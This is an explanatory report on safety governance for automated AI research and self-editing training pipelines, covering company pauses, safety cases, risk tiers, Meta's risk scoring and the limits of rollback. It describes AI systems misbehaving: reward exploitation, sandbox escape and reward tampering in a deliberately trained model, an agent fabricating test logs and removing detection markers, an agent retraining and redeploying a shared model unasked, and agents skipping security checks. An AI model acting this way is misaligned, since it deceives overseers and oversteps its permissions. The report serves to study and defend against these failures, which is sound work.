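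That freeze controlled edits rather than behaviour, so the developers use both kinds of control. Anthropic also has automated reviewers check changes to infrastructure code before they merge. The developers' practice differs from a tier scheme mainly in emphasis, because they don't rely on having judged every change correctly.

### What stopped and what resumed

| What stopped | When | Latest reported state |
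|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal use of its long-running model | Before 20 July 2026 | Limited access restored, with monitoring of whole sequences |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October |
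| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models | After the July incidents | Resumed under new rules for partners |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, reported on 31 August | Most training resumed, with some environments awaiting manual review or a better classifier |

The September halt followed another incident. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI tightened its security before resuming training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. So OpenAI's decision that it was safe to restart didn't mean it had found all the weaknesses.

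OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's safeguards as of 18 November. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the research system. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outside users.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report from a Japanese news site, says that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds are for carrying out the order and are separate from the 30 minutes that the August rules give people to decide. The decision is probably still the slow part for most alerts, but an automatic stop removes the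 need for one where the forbidden event is easy to define.

### Safety cases before a run

A rule for stopping a run doesn't settle whether the run should have started. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

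Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, saying developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

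A safety case for a training run might make four claims and support each with evidence:

- The training doesn't reward harmful shortcuts. Evidence could come from a review of the environments and of high-scoring answers.
- The model can't get out of its sandbox. Evidence could come from attempts by earlier checkpoints to escape.
- If the model misbehaves, the monitors will notice. Evidence could come from planted examples of misbehaviour.
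- The company can stop the run in time. Evidence could come from timed drills.

This illustration is simplified, but OpenAI's guidelines address similar issues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists using cleaner training data, attacking the sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier runs, and storing transcripts where nobody can overwrite them. It also lists a live monitor that pages someone and automatically pauses the affected run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company.

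A safety case could also help sort edits, because it states what the safety of the run depends on. Cutting the learning rate probably would not affect any of the four claims. Reducing the logs would undermine the third, and reweighting the reward would require someone to recheck the first. Even a seemingly minor edit would need fresh approval if it affected the evidence for any claim.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought full implementation would be far better than current practice but wasn't sure it would be enough. So far OpenAI decides whether the argument in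 a safety case is good, and much depends on who makes that decision.

### Tiers for whole systems

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened. Its tiers, which are closer to the developers' approach, classify a whole AI system by the harm it can be expected to cause, while Lonkar's classify a change. The tier determines in advance what the developer must do, from adding safeguards to halting development or deployment.

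The four tiers in the memo's example are acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. A system with an 85% chance of relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while one with chances of 95% and 5% might not be. If one serious harm counts as much as 100 minor ones, the expected harm is $0.85 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1.85$ for the first system and $0.95 + 0.05 \times 100 = 5.95$ for the second, with almost all of the increase coming from serious harm.

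Caputo and colleagues want developers to classify a system repeatedly, starting before pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and continuing after deployment. Estimating the harm a system could cause requires modeling how it would happen, including what malicious users can do and how well safeguards work. They note that numerical estimates would also let risk managers set risk budgets across development and deployment.

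This scheme would be hard to use for systems that edit their own training. If an agent makes 131 proposals between two classification points, the developer handles them all under the earlier tier, even if one of them makes the model much more capable. The memo also says that the severity of losing control of an AI system is particularly hard to estimate. It recommends basing tiers on written scenarios when numbers don't work, and on capabilities when scenarios don't work either. OpenAI's August rules use capability tiers, since they depend on whether a model is at the level of Sol or Astra.

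### Proposals from outside the companies

In 2024, a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance, but they didn't settle what would count as meaningful approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They propose four minimum safeguards, tied to two thresholds.

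The first threshold is the point at which AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering. A laboratory reaches it when going without the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should have two safeguards:

1. **Understanding.** People thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its systems and makes sure they are safe. They don't rely on an AI system to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.
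2. **Detection of misused compute.** The company can tell if its agents start unauthorised training runs or use large amounts of computation for purposes nobody intended.

The second threshold concerns rapid growth in catastrophic capabilities, meaning those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. A laboratory crosses it if its agents could reach such capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. They would also have to do it with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. Two more safeguards should be in place by then:

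3. **Disclosure.** The company rapidly tells its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models it uses only internally.
4. **Security.** The company can stop outsiders, employees and its own AI systems from stealing critical software such as model weights.

The first safeguard is the most relevant to training pipelines. It is very demanding, because a person who approves every edit but no longer understands how the edits work together wouldn't satisfy it. The figures that laboratories publish on how much code AI writes don't show whether a laboratory has crossed the first threshold, which is about lost productivity. Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as communication tools that don't bind anyone, so crossing one wouldn't stop a run.

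Sarma and colleagues at RAND classify the activities that contribute to AI self-improvement and propose policy options meant to work at a range of development speeds. They treat research agents inside laboratories as a present security problem because these agents have insider access to sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one could subtly influence later AI systems, which is a reason to monitor the agent that makes the edits as well as the model being trained. The researchers also note that laboratories don't systematically report the share of research that is automated, the compute that AI-directed experiments receive, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

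The most detailed list of policies is from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make 23 recommendations. They were responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the capacity to "pace" automated AI development, without saying exactly what pacing would involve.

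Fist and colleagues define it conditionally. Someone specifies which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company exceeds the threshold, it has incentives to move compute and staff from that activity into applications of existing AI or into safety work. AI could still improve much faster than it does now under this approach, which is less strict than a halt. The approach applies to broad activities, so it wouldn't determine whether a particular edit to a reward should go ahead.

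Several of their recommendations would help outsiders see what is happening. Congress would require transparency about risk management and incidents, and protect whistleblowers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would get at least $84 million a year and write guidelines for managing rapid improvement in AI capabilities. Government and industry would develop technology to verify how computers are used, including a fully verifiable data centre. Many of the other recommendations concern areas such as chip exports, biosecurity and electricity supply.

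In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) supported the proposals by comparing AI development to driving a car with an accelerator but no brake and few instruments. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he was partly describing his own industry. Not everyone thinks the problem is so urgent. At a July 2025 workshop organised by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some experts saw automated AI research as a possible source of major surprises, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

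### Who sets the limits and who checks them

The companies currently do most of both. OpenAI's staff decide whether a model may move to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may review those decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of acceptable risk an important political question that governments have so far left to the developers.

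A company that sets its own limits can also loosen them. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it softened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It still paused some of its training later that year, but the weaker commitment gives outsiders less to hold it to.

Existing legal duties apply to little of what happens in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under a California law and the EU AI Act, applies its risk processes to models that OpenAI has released. It includes internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight, so a training run on an unreleased model could be mostly outside the framework.

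On 16 October, three US agencies (the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. Before restarting, they should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also preserve the model weights and environments that investigators will need.

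Treating a broken monitor as a reason to stop is a useful addition because it would prevent a run from continuing unobserved, whether the monitor crashed or an agent disabled it. The practices also recommend independent auditors, but a run may start or resume once the company's senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

OpenAI says it wants mandatory rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks Congress for national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company also wants international standards for what counts as good evidence of safety. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. This body could make the companies' rules more consistent, but it would be independent of them only if outsiders had real power in it.

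### A halt comes after the change has acted

The main objection to this approach is that a change has already had some effect by the time a monitor raises an alarm. Even stopping the run immediately can't undo the release of data an agent has sent outside the company. The delay can also be much longer than 30 minutes. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after finding that the model had learned to exploit its rewards.

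Some harmful changes might never set off these alarms. OpenAI's investigators look for misconduct such as data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. Edit (b), a data filter that accidentally removes most of a subject, doesn't cause any misconduct, so the run would look normal but produce a worse model. Monitoring for misconduct therefore can't replace tests of what the model has learned.

People who favour watching the whole run can reply that many harms can't be foreseen from the edit, and the Mythos Preview episode supports them. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that didn't mention one, apparently because other environments did. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Someone reading the description of that reward would probably have approved it.

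Anthropic also showed how far the effects of flawed environments can spread by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less, as did the same model before this training.

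But this experiment also supports checking edits. Anthropic had already identified all 80 environments as exploitable, so a good gate could have kept them out of training even though the extent of the harm was unpredictable.

Testing a finished model isn't a reliable substitute for watching whole training runs or stopping them. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents did. It also expects monitoring to get harder as models advance.

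Monitoring also works only if people take the alerts seriously. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. Reviewers would face 100 false alarms a day, which would take 50 hours to rule out at half an hour each, and they will be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flagged environments as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

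## Can the risk of a change be judged before it is made?

A tier scheme works only if people can estimate, before a change goes live, how much damage it could do. People who favour watching whole training runs think this is often impossible. The best evidence that risk can be predicted comes from ordinary software, where Meta has scored code changes by risk since at least 2023 and published the results.

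### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a proposed code change, or diff, is to cause a serious fault that affects users. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of calculating it. A simple statistical model uses about a dozen facts, such as how much code the diff changes, how many files it touches, whether earlier changes to those files caused incidents, and how experienced the author is. A language model fine-tuned on past diffs instead uses the diff's title, the changed code and the author's list of tests.

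Abreu and colleagues trained both models on 855,282 diffs, of which 1,981 had caused incidents, and tested them on 181,052 later diffs, of which 305 had. The table gives the share of those 305 that each model would have caught if Meta had held back only the diffs the model rated riskiest. Holding back 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs at random would, on average, catch the same share.

| Diffs held back | Statistical model | Best language model |
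|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Meta uses the 5% level at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix problems, and the 50% level in busy periods such as Black Friday. An engineer whose diff is over the limit can revise it, wait, or ask a manager for an exception.

These risk scores are much better for ranking changes than for judging any one of them. At the 10% level, the language model would have held back about 18,100 diffs to catch 129 incidents, so only about one in 140 of those diffs was harmful. It would have let through the diffs that caused the other 176 incidents. A score like this can help people decide which changes to review first, but it can't establish that a particular change is safe.

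The statistical approach also seems to work in practice. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, report that Meta used it during a winter holiday period, when the company would once have frozen much of its code, and held back only 16% of diffs. Engineers landed 42% more changes than in the same period a year earlier, and there were 52% fewer outages. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements at Meta may explain part of the drop in outages.

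Meta now uses the score to decide which AI-written changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers were submitting 51% more code changes per month than a year earlier, mostly because of AI agents, and that reviewers were falling behind. Meta's system, RADAR, is probably the closest thing to working risk tiers for automated changes, although it covers ordinary code and not training.

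RADAR treats changes differently depending on their source. To be approved automatically, a diff from an AI tool normally has to be among the safest 20% by risk score. Meta can relax this to the safest 50% if the tool's instructions for that kind of task have a 60-day record of no incidents and few reversals. A separate language-model reviewer then reads the code, and any sign of risk rules out automatic approval. Meta also bars instructions with "test" in their name, so that nobody automates changes to the test system without human oversight.

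When the paper was written, RADAR had landed more than 331,000 diffs. The diffs it reviewed caused incidents a fiftieth as often as other diffs, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the half of diffs with the safer scores caused about 35 of the 305 incidents, so sorting by score alone would have given that half an incident rate about one-eighth that of the riskier half. The RADAR figures are therefore good evidence that Meta can pick out low-risk changes in advance, but not that automated review is as good as human review of the same changes.

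Other companies are trying similar methods. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that a model at Prime Video flagged 78.8% of the risky changes in data from 2024, and that 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. Prime Video had not yet tried the model during live events.

### Why training is harder to predict

Meta had almost 2,000 incidents to learn from, and its experts had traced each one to a cause. Outages are also easy to notice. A training pipeline offers much less to learn from. The agents in AutoRL adopted twenty changes in one run, so a laboratory would need about 43,000 such runs to collect as many changes as Meta used.

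The outcomes are harder to label too. A bad reward may produce a model that behaves well until it is given an unusual task months later. By then, the weights reflect hundreds of edits, and an engineer can't simply remove one to see whether the problem disappears.

Minor failures are common enough to study. AutoRL's agents withdrew four of their twenty changes, and a few thousand such cases might be enough to train a model that predicts withdrawals. But that model might miss more serious failures, because a change that teaches an AI system to deceive its monitors may not resemble one that soon lowers accuracy.

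Even for ordinary software, risk prediction is more advanced for code changes than for configuration changes. Meta describes its risk models for these as research at an earlier stage. Many changes to training, such as lowering the learning rate, are configuration changes.

### When graders saw the models' reasoning

OpenAI made a training error whose effects remain uncertain even after a detailed investigation. Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. If a grader also sees the reasoning and bases rewards on it, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and leave out its real intentions. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the grader.

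OpenAI accidentally gave graders access to the models' reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It discovered this after building an automatic detector for the problem and scanning earlier training runs. It shared a draft of its findings with outside researchers, who assessed them in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

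To look for damage, OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders that didn't see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also found no clear sign that the affected models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded models' reasoning during training, and the properties it measured didn't change. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to this pressure than the training of any affected released model had.

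Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about rare behaviour. If a model used to mention a harmful goal in one chain of thought in a thousand, and the grading taught it to stop, the published tests could miss the change, although OpenAI's staff may have read enough transcripts to rule it out. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had suppressed such warnings.

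Part of the difficulty is the scale of the training. The reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the error affected 1.5% of them, and the reasoning changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time, that would still be

$$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \times 10^9$$

tokens. This could be more than almost all the published experiments on the subject have used, so their results may not carry over.

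Anthropic made the same mistake, as it acknowledges in its account of its flawed environments. The mistake affected 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's review. In an earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem, so even well-informed outsiders couldn't tell that OpenAI had made the mistake too.

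The episode gives some support to both sides. Nobody could have calculated the harm in advance, since experts still can't rule out some harm after the fact. But the type of error is easy to recognise, because software can check whether a model's reasoning reaches a grader. A rule that puts every change to a grader's inputs in the highest tier wouldn't need a forecast of the damage. It would still have missed this case unless software looked for such changes automatically, because the change was accidental and nobody would have submitted it for approval.

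### Small edits with large effects

A small edit can have a large effect, and *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. The paper reports tests of changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, and uses the term "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended or harmful behaviour.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and wrote down the strategies that had helped. Its weights did not change. Before it had these notes, it refused 99.4% of requests in a test set of harmful coding tasks. With the notes, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

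A tier scheme based on permanence could easily miss this. The Auton framework, for instance, puts written lessons on the lowest level of self-improvement. The notes were also easy to read, but a person checking them for software advice would have had little reason to test whether the agent still refused harmful requests. When the researchers told the agent to treat its notes as reference material only, the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%, far below where it started.

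Small changes to weights can matter just as much. The Rio Times reports that researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised its score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. This edit was beneficial, but it shows that the number of weights changed is a poor guide to how much a change will affect a model.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave Meta's self-editing Hyperagents system some practice tasks where a routine website security check got in the way. The system instructed its coding agent to skip the check. Later versions inherited this single instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after more practice on clean ones.

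### Harmless edits that combine badly

Some changes do no harm until the system combines them with others. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to revise an agent's workflow over 20 rounds to improve its programming. The winning workflow generated three answers and then chose among them, which looks like a sensible way to improve quality. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the last step sometimes selected more detailed answers that were also more harmful.

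They found a similar problem with tools. In each of 25 cases, an agent completed a harmless task and could save a tool it had made. It then faced a second task in which careless use of the tool would be dangerous. Across eight language models, agents behaved unsafely on the second task 65.5% of the time on average. In nearly half of those failures, the tool itself was secure and the agent used it unsafely. Inspecting each tool when the agent created it couldn't have caught these failures.

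A test by Irregular, a lab that studies the security of AI agents, came closer to training. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a coding agent and an application that ran on the same open model. The application was supposed to translate plain English into an invented query language, but it got every held-out test wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to fix this. Irregular did not mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new version.

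The agent retrained the model and put the new version into use, which changed the application and every later copy of the agent. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had the weights and tools, and less likely when the application offered an obvious fix. They completed the whole process less reliably than they proposed it.

The retraining also had effects nobody asked for. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that Irregular planted six fake pieces of information in the training data, including an API key and a home address, and that the new model could reproduce three of them. In a related test, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned.

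Training and deploying a model can both be legitimate steps in a repair. But as Irregular points out, permission for each step isn't permission for a lasting change to a model that many services share. Assigning a tier to the task "fix the application" would have badly misjudged the risk. A scheme that instead assigned the tier at deployment, based on what was about to change, would have detected the new weights and could have paused for approval.

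### When an AI describes its own edit

If an agent writes both an edit and its description, a mistake or a false claim in the description can put the edit in the wrong tier. The blog post *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a case from the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. According to the post, the agent fabricated logs to make it appear that it had run tests, and removed markers that its developers had added to detect made-up output.

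This can be a problem even when an agent isn't lying, because it may misunderstand what its edit does. Also, if developers keep the agents whose changes go live most often, they might select for agents that write routine-sounding descriptions, whatever the edit contains.

Meta's risk score may have this kind of weakness. The language-model version reads the diff's title and test plan, which the diff's author writes. These are useful when the author is an engineer with a reputation to protect, but an AI author could affect its own score by how it words them. Abreu and colleagues tested their models on diffs from 2023, before AI agents wrote much of Meta's code.

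### Ways to reduce misclassification

People who favour tiers have good but incomplete replies to these problems. One is to classify an edit by the component it touches, regardless of its size. This would put Irregular's retrained model and a change to a grader's inputs in a high tier. It wouldn't help with the coding agent's notes or the three-answer workflow, because neither touched a component that most people consider dangerous.

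Records of past incidents can also identify dangerous components better than experts do. Before it had a risk model, Meta asked experts to choose the parts of its code that most needed protection. Mockus and colleagues calculated that holding back changes to those parts would have affected 27.3% of diffs and caught 38% of incidents, which isn't much better than choosing at random. A model that learned from past incidents which files were risky would have caught 56% while holding back the same number of diffs. Scoring the whole change raised this only to 60.8%, so most of the improvement came from using the record of incidents.

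This is a problem for tier schemes in training, which have to rely on expert opinion because there is so little data on past changes. The evaluator is an exception, because the argument for putting it in a high tier doesn't depend on how often it breaks.

Another reply is to put a change in a higher tier whenever its risk is unclear. RADAR works roughly like this, and it is the safer default if reviewers have time. But at Meta's 50% level, they would review about 335 diffs for every one that caused an incident, which makes careless approvals more likely. The rule also works only if something about the change raises a doubt, and the three-answer workflow probably wouldn't have raised one.

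A trial can correct a wrong tier if it measures the right things and lasts long enough. The coding agent's refusals fell so far that even a short safety test would have revealed the problem, but a trial that measured only the quality of its repairs would have missed it. In one of Shao and colleagues' simulations, a customer-service agent learned from its past cases over 100 rounds. It would have passed a 50-round trial, because it behaved safely until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. In the few rounds before the decline, it had given an unjustified refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds please customers.

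When models trained on data they had generated themselves, their safety fell slowly over 200 steps. Gradual harm like this requires a fixed reference version to compare against, like the one Lonkar uses to stop small losses from adding up.

The remaining reply is to have something other than the proposer choose the tier. Shao and colleagues' results suggest that it helps to make assessing risk a separate job. They created 371 test samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn each sample into a tool. The best model refused only 7.28% of the time. It refused 69.0% of the time when the instructions also told it to assess each project's safety first, so it could evidently spot many of the problems but hadn't been looking for them.

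The classifier still accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples, which supports Lonkar's view that a classifier shouldn't be the only barrier. A classifier should also read the edit itself, not just the proposer's summary, and it shouldn't be rewarded for letting changes through.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of a tier scheme would resemble Abreu and colleagues' test of the risk score, with a few additions for training:

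1. The scheme assigns a tier to each edit before anyone sees the results, and the edits it is tested on come later than those used to design it.
2. People who don't know the tiers assess the effects of every edit, or of a random sample from each tier. Checking only the high-tier edits would leave the scheme's most dangerous mistakes undiscovered.
3. The assessment covers safety as well as performance, and it continues long enough to catch delayed effects.
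4. The researchers compare the harm caught at a given amount of review with simpler rules, such as choosing edits at random or by size.
5. The sample includes groups of edits that are harmless separately, and edits with misleading descriptions.

If Meta sent a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and let RADAR handle the rest, it could compare the two kinds of review directly, which would help to settle questions that can't be settled from the RADAR figures.

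Lonkar, Wang and Qi, and Roitman haven't put their proposals for sorting automated changes through a test like this.

When harm is rare, such a test needs a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 low-tier edits is harmful, researchers would need to check about 3,000 edits and find no harmful ones. AutoRL's Qwen3-4B run adopted nine parameter changes, the kind of edit most likely to be low-tier, so collecting 3,000 would take more than 300 similar runs. A large laboratory could probably manage that for edits whose damage shows up quickly. For damage that appears only in a later model, it would also have to follow each edit through the next round of training.

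## Does rollback undo a change?

Tier schemes depend on rollback because a change that people can easily reverse needs less checking beforehand. But "reversing" a change can mean switching a setting back, restoring the earlier model, or undoing everything the changed model has done since. A saved checkpoint lets a team restore the earlier model, but it doesn't undo the changed model's effects on data, decisions and other models.

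### What a training rollback has to restore

The weights are only part of the state of a training run. A complete rollback restores six things:

| Part | What happens if the rollback leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Weights | The model keeps what it learned under the change. |
| Optimiser state | Gradients from the bad run continue to push the restored weights. |
| Data and position in it | The model repeats some problems, skips others, or trains on data that a withdrawn filter selected. |
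| Code and settings | The fault returns at the next step. |
| Evaluator version | The team compares scores from two different tests. |
| Random seeds | It is harder to tell whether the restored run differs because of the change or by chance. |

The optimiser state is easy to overlook in a rollback. A common optimiser keeps a fading sum of past gradients, $v \leftarrow \beta v + g$, and moves the weights by $-\eta v$. If $\beta = 0.9$ and a rollback restores the weights but not $v$, about 35% of the old sum is still acting on the weights ten steps later, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Even restoring everything may not reproduce a large run exactly, because its many processors can add numbers in a different order each time.

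Engineers already automate much of this for technical faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that detects faults in large training jobs, locates their cause and starts recovery. Its controller runs outside the training job. But the system is meant to reduce lost training time. A failed machine is also easier to handle than a bad reward, because the failure is obvious and usually stops the run before other models learn from it.

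### Following a reweighted reward

Edit (c), which makes a reward count brevity for more and correctness for less, shows how far a change can spread:

1. At step 100, the pipeline saves a checkpoint of model A, and an agent reweights the reward.
2. By step 300, model A gives shorter answers and often skips checking its work.
3. Model A writes 50,000 worked solutions, which the team adds to the training data for its successor, model B.
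4. Model B learns from the solutions and goes into use.
5. An engineer notices that both models skip checks, and traces the problem to the reward.

| Possible rollback | What it restores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the reward back | The rule for later training | Model A's weights keep the effects of 200 steps under the new reward. |
| Restore model A from step 100 | Model A | The solutions and model B are unchanged, and model A loses anything useful it learned in those 200 steps. |
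| Delete the 50,000 solutions | The training data for later models | Model B has already learned from them. |
| Restore model B from before it saw the solutions | Model B | Users have already acted on its answers, and other systems may have used them too. |
| Contact users and correct the answers | Some of the outside harm | Some decisions can't be reversed. |

Filtering the solutions instead of deleting them all might not be enough. Gong and colleagues cite research on "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on a trait through data it generates, even though the data doesn't openly express that trait. Model B could therefore still pick up a trait from the remaining solutions after a filter removed every suspiciously short one.

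A real case at OpenAI followed much the same path, although it isn't known to have started with an automated change. OpenAI's April 2026 post *Where the goblins came from* explains that its models had begun to mention goblins and similar creatures so often because a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that contained them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that, in 76.2% of the data sets in OpenAI's audit, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

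The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The remaining third came from responses outside that personality, because the habit had spread. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit, especially when the company reuses the model's outputs as training data.

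In March, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward, and filtered creature words such as "goblin" out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the same habit when they tested it. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex that suppressed the habit but did not remove it from the weights. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creature words.

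This habit was harmless, and it was unusually easy to find because anyone can search for the word "goblin". If a reward had taught the models to leave out inconvenient caveats, the investigation would probably have taken longer, and more models might have learned that habit in the meantime.

### Restoring a file and restoring behaviour

Rollback works well when a saved copy contains everything that changed. Wang and Qi compared an airline-booking agent's results before a prompt edit with its results after they restored the old prompt. When they repeated the test without any edit, only 95% of task outcomes matched, because the agent and the simulated customer both vary between runs. Restoring the saved prompt gave the same level of agreement, to within about four percentage points.

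They also tried reversing prompt edits without the saved copy, by having the system write a new edit to undo the old one. Three such attempts left agreement 16 points below the normal level. This supports keeping exact copies, at least of prompts.

Wang and Qi's description of an agent covers its weights, prompt, tools and skills, but not its memory. Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that memory can prevent a rollback from restoring the old behaviour, because reverting the original file does not undo the influence the change has already had on other parts of the agent.

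To test this, Tallam gave an agent a file describing it as careful and open about uncertainty, then edited the file to make it concise and decisive. The agent then dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose what to remember. Finally, Tallam restored the original file but kept the memories. A second language model scored the agent's answers to five ambiguous tasks, such as whether to approve a software fix.

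| Condition | Decisive style | Match with the current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the change that survived was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

Someone who checked only the file would have thought the rollback was complete. But the result isn't very surprising, because the memories recorded that users wanted fast and confident answers. Clearing the memories along with the edit would have restored the model's exact original input, so this ratchet comes from an incomplete rollback. Training is harder to reverse this way because nobody can isolate one lesson in a model's weights and delete it.

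Tallam then ran a larger pilot with two small models, ten tasks and a fixed set of 50 memories unrelated to the tasks. After the file was restored, about 78% of the drift in the answers' meaning remained in one model and 80% in the other. But answers after the rollback were about as far from the originals as answers under the edited description with no memories. The extra text may simply have changed the answers, and Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't show that memory was the cause.

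Tallam also gives a rough formula for how hard each part of an agent is to govern:

$$g = \frac{\mu c(1-r)}{o+\varepsilon},$$

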